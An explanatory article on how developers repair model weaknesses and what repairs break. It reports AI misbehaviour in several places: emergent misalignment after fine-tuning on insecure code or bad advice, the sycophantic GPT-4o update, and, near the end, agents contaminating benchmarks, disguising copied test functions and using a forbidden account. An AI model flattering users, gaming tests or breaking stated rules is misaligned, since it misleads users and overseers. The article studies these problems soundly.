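A test made up mostly of the old failures will not reveal the damage a repair causes. Several models pointed out an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time, and a developer might train a model to object to such questions. In an invented example, the model objects to 8% of impossible questions and no sound ones before the repair. Afterwards, it objects to 90% of impossible questions but also to 2% of sound ones.

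| Share of questions handled correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test with half impossible and half sound questions | 54.0% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary use, with 1% impossible questions | 99.1% | 97.9% |

Across 10,000 ordinary questions, the repair corrects 82 failures and creates 198 new ones. The developer would see a large improvement on the test, but users would mostly notice that the model had started to quibble.

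A small amount of over-correction matters more when the original failure is rare. Corrective data should therefore include near misses, which are questions that look like the failures but call for the old behaviour. The held-out test should include more of these. For multiplication, they could be addition problems with the same numbers, or texts that contain two numbers but ask for no calculation. The developer also needs to estimate how common each kind of question is in real use.

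### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training data can also change a model's character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the subtly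 wrong ones produced slightly more. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The models trained on correct answers stayed aligned.

The researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that training on wrong answers strengthens such characters because they would plausibly give those answers. The model then behaves like such a character in other contexts too.

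#### How often it happens

The rate of bad answers varies widely. On 168 unrelated prompts, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 27.3% after bad sports advice and 34.5% after bad financial advice. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust at all.

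Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison of eight open models and 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They scored each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

score = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suspect that their training method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design, so its low average may not mean that the model is safe from other kinds of training.

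Training on wrong mathematics answers made the models more deceptive on the broader test, with a score of 0.31. If a model had been deceptive in half of the test cases before training, that score would mean about 65% afterwards. A developer who checked only the eight questions that most earlier studies used would have missed the change, because the models gave no misaligned replies to them.

Some of what looks like misalignment may also be loss of ability. After training, Ministral scored 6.7 percentage points lower on three ordinary benchmarks, and every model gave more incoherent answers.

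#### Correct and harmless data

Research on emergent misalignment gives little reason to worry that training on correct multiplications will misalign a model. OpenAI's control models were aligned. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same questions and found almost no misalignment.

Developers have another reason to check the answers in their training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers in the health data were wrong, and in the code data once 75% of the code was insecure. The feature for questionable characters became more active at just 5%, before the tests detected any change in behaviour. The researchers wrote these wrong answers deliberately, and none of these experiments tested accidental slips such as 231,964 for 232,064. In arithmetic,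 a program can remove all the wrong answers anyway.

Correct data can still change behaviour that the repair wasn't meant to affect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 138 fine-tuned models and found that harmless data sometimes weakened refusals of dangerous requests, even though the models still represented the requests as harmful internally. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps on harmless text written by people. A developer repairing arithmetic should rerun safety tests even if every training example is correct.

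### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

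The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, programming and general behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, since it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

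The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to try an optional early testing phase with users and to announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to change training and instructions to steer the model away from flattery.

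OpenAI's update was general rather than a repair of one capability gap, but developers also tend to combine many repairs in a single release. Testing each repair separately, as OpenAI did with its changes, doesn't show their combined effect.

### Countermeasures and their costs

#### Mixing in old data

The most direct way to limit forgetting is to keep training on old tasks during the repair. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added data approximating a model's earlier training data and penalised KL divergence. With a low penalty, the models learned the new task as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times higher almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced learning.

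Old data may also protect a model's character. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat. Five showed negligible misalignment, which the paper attributes to the chat data, but the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

Every old example adds to the compute needed for training. If the developer keeps all the new examples and mixes in an equal amount of old data, the number of tokens doubles. The mixture also protects only the capabilities that the old data covers, and a developer who repairs someone else's model may not have access to the original data.

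#### Training fewer weights

A popular method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a typical addition consists of two strips of 4,096 × 32 weights, or about 262,000 in total. Training only the addition is much cheaper, and the developer can remove it if something goes wrong.

LoRA does not prevent damage. The replay experiments found severe forgetting with LoRA alone, and *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) notes that in earlier work the smallest possible addition to a single layer was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Changing a few weights can have a large effect on the output, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that how much the weights change is a poor predictor of forgetting.

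#### Limiting movement from the original model

A developer can add the KL divergence to the training objective:

loss = loss on the new examples + β × KL divergence from the original model

A higher β keeps the model closer to its old answers, including the wrong ones the repair is meant to change. If the developer measures the divergence only on the new task, the penalty can slow learning and offer little protection elsewhere. Luo and colleagues found that such a penalty consistently reduced what GRPO learned on each new task. The penalty raised their 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but it did not help reliably across model sizes.

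Their own method instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. With this method, the same model finished at 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best other reinforcement learning method, and learned new tasks almost as well. The method requires copies of the model from before and after the earlier training.

A simpler safeguard is to stop training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the new task before they became misaligned, so stopping in time avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Developers have to run safety tests throughout training to find the right place to stop. Where developers couldn't save copies of the model during training, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

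Another option is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Chen and colleagues found that this still caused severe forgetting when the original model wrote all the answers in advance. When the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new task. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which generates answers at every step, but it can't teach the model to solve problems it never gets right. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned a science task more slowly.

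#### Merging the original and repaired models

If two models have the same design, a developer can average their weights:

merged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × repaired weights

A merge with α = 0.5 sets each weight halfway between its old and new values. The developer can try several values of α without training again. But a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights, so a halfway merge may keep much less than half of the repair, or do worse than either the original or the repaired model. Each merged version needs the same tests as a newly trained one.

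#### Rerunning earlier tests

Developers can run a fixed set of tests before and after every repair. The set should cover unrelated abilities, near misses and behaviour towards users, and developers should look at each score separately. CRAFT, for example, raised one model's finance average above the untargeted control's, even though the model did much worse on two finance tests.

When a developer tests a repaired model on many skills, some scores will drop by chance, so the developer can repeat a suspicious test with new questions before abandoning the repair. A stricter threshold for counting a drop as damage would reduce false alarms but miss more real damage.

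Fixed tests also miss problems that nobody thought to check for, as the GPT-4o update showed. When such a problem is discovered, the developer can write a test for it and run it on older versions of the model to find out when the problem began.

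## How developers repair their models in practice

Developers of general-purpose models usually list the skills they want to improve, prepare data for each, and train on all of it in one run. In such a run, a gain in one skill can come with a loss in another. A few developers have published enough detail for readers to trace a repair from the weakness they identified, through the data, to the result.

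### Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using targeted data at several stages of training. For mathematics, the developers listed skills, identified those where the model did badly, and asked people to write questions that required those skills. For programming, they generated 2.7 million synthetic examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Meta tried adding the training questions from GSM8K and MATH near the end of Llama 3's pretraining. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, which apparently didn't need the extra data. Most published repair experiments use models closer in size to the 8-billion-parameter one, so their gains may not carry over to the largest models.

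### Tülu 3 and its unseen tests

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) checked how far they had tailored their training data to the tests they used during development. Most of them were at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models' training data and code. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and aimed to improve knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following, general chat and safety.

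They collected public data for these skills and filled the gaps with synthetic examples. To keep the examples varied, they had GPT-4o write each problem with a different kind of person in mind, drawn from about 250,000 short descriptions of people. This produced about 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 programming problems and 30,000 instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. They also trained specialised mathematics models to see how high mathematics scores could go, then adjusted the general model's training mixture to get closer to those scores.

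The researchers trained the models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Throughout, they checked scores on a set of development tests. They also set aside other tests for every skill except safety, and did not look at those scores while developing the models.

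The table shows how much each score changed between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the final model, in percentage points:

| Skill | 8B: development test | 8B: unseen test | 70B: development test | 70B: unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Programming | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
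| Instruction following | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that their process generalises well. On average, the 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points on the development tests and 3.4 on the unseen ones, which fits that conclusion. The exception is mathematics, which would have looked like the most successful repair on the development tests alone because its score rose most. The model improved from 53.7% to 63.0% on MATH, but only from 49.7% to 49.8% on DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen collection of 56 types of problem.

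The programming results deserve less weight because the unseen test has only 148 tasks, and the smaller model's loss is about six of them. The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that used all the new mathematics and programming problems, so it does not measure what those problems contributed.

The instruction-following scores show how misleading a development test can be. The synthetic instructions covered the same 25 kinds of constraint as IFEval, the development test. For the unseen test, the researchers collected 52 others, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on the unseen test. The new constraints are harder, which probably explains some of the difference, but a developer who looked only at IFEval would have thought the model had nearly mastered the skill.

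### Olmo 3 and midtraining

For its next models, Ai2 did more of the targeting before fine-tuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that adding specialised data near the end of pretraining improved results on many benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate stage for such data, called midtraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions.

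The researchers tested each source of data by comparing a small training run that included it, often of 5 or 10 billion tokens, with a similar run that didn't. They then tested complete mixtures at full size and fine-tuned the resulting models to see whether the gains lasted. Testing complete mixtures can catch harmful combinations like the one behind the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

One new dataset targeted habits that help with both mathematics and programming, such as backtracking and checking one's work. Its tasks included debugging programs and working backwards from an answer to the original problem. Adding it raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics test and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests, compared with training on other mathematics and code data, which is close to an untargeted control. But GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote the new examples, so the model may have benefited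 from stronger teachers as well as from the choice of skills.

Over five rounds of changes to the whole mixture, the average mathematics score rose from 47.4% to 57.1% and the programming score from 23.4% to 27.7%. The true improvement is probably larger, because the earlier mixtures still contained leaked test questions.

To see what more specialisation would cost, Ettinger and colleagues also trained on two lopsided mixtures. The scores are in percent:

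| Midtraining mixture | Mathematics | Programming | Multiple choice outside science | Written answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The final mixture scored 3.5 points lower than the specialised one in mathematics and 4.4 points lower in programming, but more than seven points higher on each kind of general question. A developer who tested only mathematics and programming would have chosen the specialised mixture, which was the wrong one for a general assistant.

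Formatting also caused a failure that looked like a lost skill. When the researchers included the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, one model's GSM8K score fell from 49.43% to zero. The model had started writing these markers in its answers, which mainly disrupted the program that read the answers. Replacing the markers with ordinary text avoided most of the drop.

### A specialised model from 2026

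Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* began with more specific weaknesses. Besides running the experiment with targeted questions described earlier, the team addressed the mismatch between the formal terms in technical standards and the language of buyers, who write informally and misspell product codes. They had another model rewrite industrial documents in ten genres and eight styles, including troubleshooting notes and conversations with customers.

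In a trial with a 4-billion-parameter model, training on the original documents raised the score on a test of industrial knowledge by 2.5 points. Training on documents rewritten in a single style raised it by 5.1 points, and using several styles raised it by 6.7. Using several styles also avoided the small loss of general knowledge that came with a single style. The evidence that variety helps is fairly convincing because the team compared several styles with a single style. However, the team had used failures on the same test to guide its choice of training data, so it treats the test as a development test.

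### Adding data during pretraining or afterwards

A developer with a limited supply of specialised data can save it for fine-tuning or mix some into pretraining. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares the two. The researchers pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, using only general web text for some and including a small share of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs for others. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens. At a 2% share, pretraining covered that dataset about 13 times (0.02 × 200 billion / 300 million).

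Early exposure reduced the final loss on new specialised text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but the score on MATH rose by up to six points. Models with early exposure also forgot less during fine-tuning, probably because they had less to learn and their weights changed less. Mixing general text into fine-tuning did not give models without early exposure the same advantage.

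Early exposure helped most when the skill was rare in the general data. In a separate English-to-Japanese translation experiment, the relative benefit rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%. The best share of specialised data also depended on how long training ran. A 10% share worked best in runs under 30 billion tokens, but 2% was better beyond 240 billion, because a larger share would have repeated the same examples too often.

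DatologyAI sells data curation, so it benefits if companies prepare specialised data before pretraining. The early-exposure models also saw the specialised data more often in total. The researchers tried to rule this out as the explanation by giving the other models the best number of fine-tuning passes they could find.

A small amount of independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In multiplication experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, mixing long numbers into the training data from the start worked better than fine-tuning on them later. Alibaba found that further pretraining followed by fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone by 2.97 points at turning buyers' requests into structured searches. However, the further pretraining also added a great deal of new data, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

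Even if data works better when added early, a developer who discovers a gap after pretraining can't go back without a lot more training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the main pretraining stage took about 45 days and midtraining about a day and a half. Midtraining is therefore a practical stage for repairs that need too much data for fine-tuning, while changes to the pretraining data usually have to wait for the next model.

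### Agents that train other models

AI agents can now do much of this work themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agent had to find or write data, choose a training method and submit a trained model. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

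The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives the best agent's score as 27.9%. Much of the early improvement probably came from teaching the base models to follow instructions and answer in the expected format, since a few solved examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training.

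Agents did better on narrow targets. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had also trained its version for many other uses, so this does not mean the agent was better at training models in general.

Newer agents have narrowed the overall gap. On SmolLM3-3B, one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5% for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and 27.5% for one using GPT-5.5. The official version scored 44.8%.

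#### Building data from earlier failures

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents a more structured way to work. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the results of earlier rounds and chooses a problem to fix.
2. It selects or writes training data for that problem, then checks the data for errors, duplicates and leaked test questions.
3. It trains the model with a standard program.
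4. It runs the benchmark, examines 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the format of the questions.
5. It records what it did for the next round.

In one run on health advice, the agent found that the model still did poorly on tasks such as explaining procedures and summarising travel precautions. The agent wrote more examples of these tasks, and the score rose again late in the run. When the researchers removed the evaluation instructions, the agent mostly kept the same data and tried different training settings.

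With GPT-5.4, AutoTrainess averaged 26.94% on PostTrainBench, compared with 23.21% for the same agent without the added structure. With the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the score from 12.13% to 19.58%. The GPT-5.4 gain is less certain than it looks because Rank and colleagues measured much the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without AutoTrainess, at 20.2%. That is three points lower, a difference nearly as large as the reported gain. The two groups used different graphics processors.

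The instructions for training mattered more than those for preparing data. On Qwen3-4B, removing the training instructions lowered the full system's score from 32.6% to 20.2%, while removing the data instructions lowered it to 29.1%. Many of the successful changes made the training examples look more like the benchmark, so an automated repair can raise a score a great deal without giving the model much new ability.

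Other systems use similar loops. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes ANDES, which uses diagnostic reports to decide what data to generate next.

#### When a repair becomes cheating

Rank and colleagues banned agents from training models on test questions, but a model that checked the agents' work still flagged 23 cases of contamination in one group of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it added a suffix to the names of functions copied from a programming test, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded an entire science test and repeated it ten times. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score.

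Some agents broke other rules. After hours of failed training, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an OpenAI account to generate data, although it had earlier acknowledged that this was forbidden. Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that its developer had already fine-tuned.

One violation was almost identical to an ordinary repair. Claude Opus 4.6 looked at which function-calling questions the model had failed, then wrote training data for those failures. Rank and colleagues counted this as contamination because the same questions determined the final score. The procedure would have been legitimate if the agent had diagnosed the failures on separate questions.

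AutoTrainess comes close to this line by design. Its agents see questions, correct answers and the model's mistakes from the benchmark on which they are trying to raise its score, and they use them to plan new data. Filtering out copied questions does not remove the advantage of having seen the benchmark.

### How the ARC-AGI gap closed

A large gap can also close without any public evidence of a targeted repair. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of small, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

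The last 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra came from the adapted setup, since the model was the same in both tests. It could already solve the remaining environments with that setup, so more training data was not the only way to close that part of the gap.

The cause of the much larger rise from under 1% is less clear. The companies may have trained their models on similar games, but better general reasoning, longer attempts and better use of past moves could all have contributed. The scores alone don't show which of these mattered. To find out, researchers would need to test an otherwise identical model that had never practised on similar games, or use unfamiliar games from designers whose work the developers had not seen.

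### The dispute over training skill by skill

Critics see the amount of targeted training as evidence that models generalise poorly. The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that companies would not need to build separate exercises for using a web browser or a spreadsheet if their models learned as people do. A new employee can learn an unfamiliar task without a course designed for every part of the job. On this view, each repair adds a skill but the model still generalises poorly, and developers will never finish adding skills because so many jobs depend on local knowledge.

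One reply is that targeted training can make economic sense even for a model that learns well, because a company can teach a common skill once and give it to every copy of the model, while each human employee has to learn it separately. So the use of targeted training is weaker evidence that a model generalises poorly than a trained skill failing to carry over to new situations.

Others expect that training on enough different skills will eventually produce broad transfer. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and so has an interest in the answer, argued this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a separate model for each language task. GPT-3 could do many of these tasks when given a few examples in the prompt, because it had trained on a much larger and more varied body of text. Mechanize expects reinforcement learning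 to go through a similar change once developers train on thousands of varied environments.

Developers' results are mixed on whether gains from targeted training carry over to other tasks. Tülu 3's large gain on MATH barely carried over to another mathematics test. But when Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and written reasoning from many subjects to Olmo 3's midtraining, while keeping the total number of tokens the same, all six groups of skills they measured improved. Ai2's instruction-following scores also suggest that a narrow skill can become broader. Its OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights scored 85.8% on IFEval and 36.4% on IFBench, a test of less familiar constraints. Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 93.8% and 68.1%. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to any one change.

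The two sides disagree most about what happens as the list of trained skills grows. To test this, a developer could train models on 10, 100 and 1,000 skills, using the same total amount of data for each model, then test every model on skills that none of them were trained on. If training on more skills produces transfer, scores on the untrained skills should rise with the number of trained ones. If those scores stay flat while scores on the trained skills improve, Patel's interpretation is more likely to be right.
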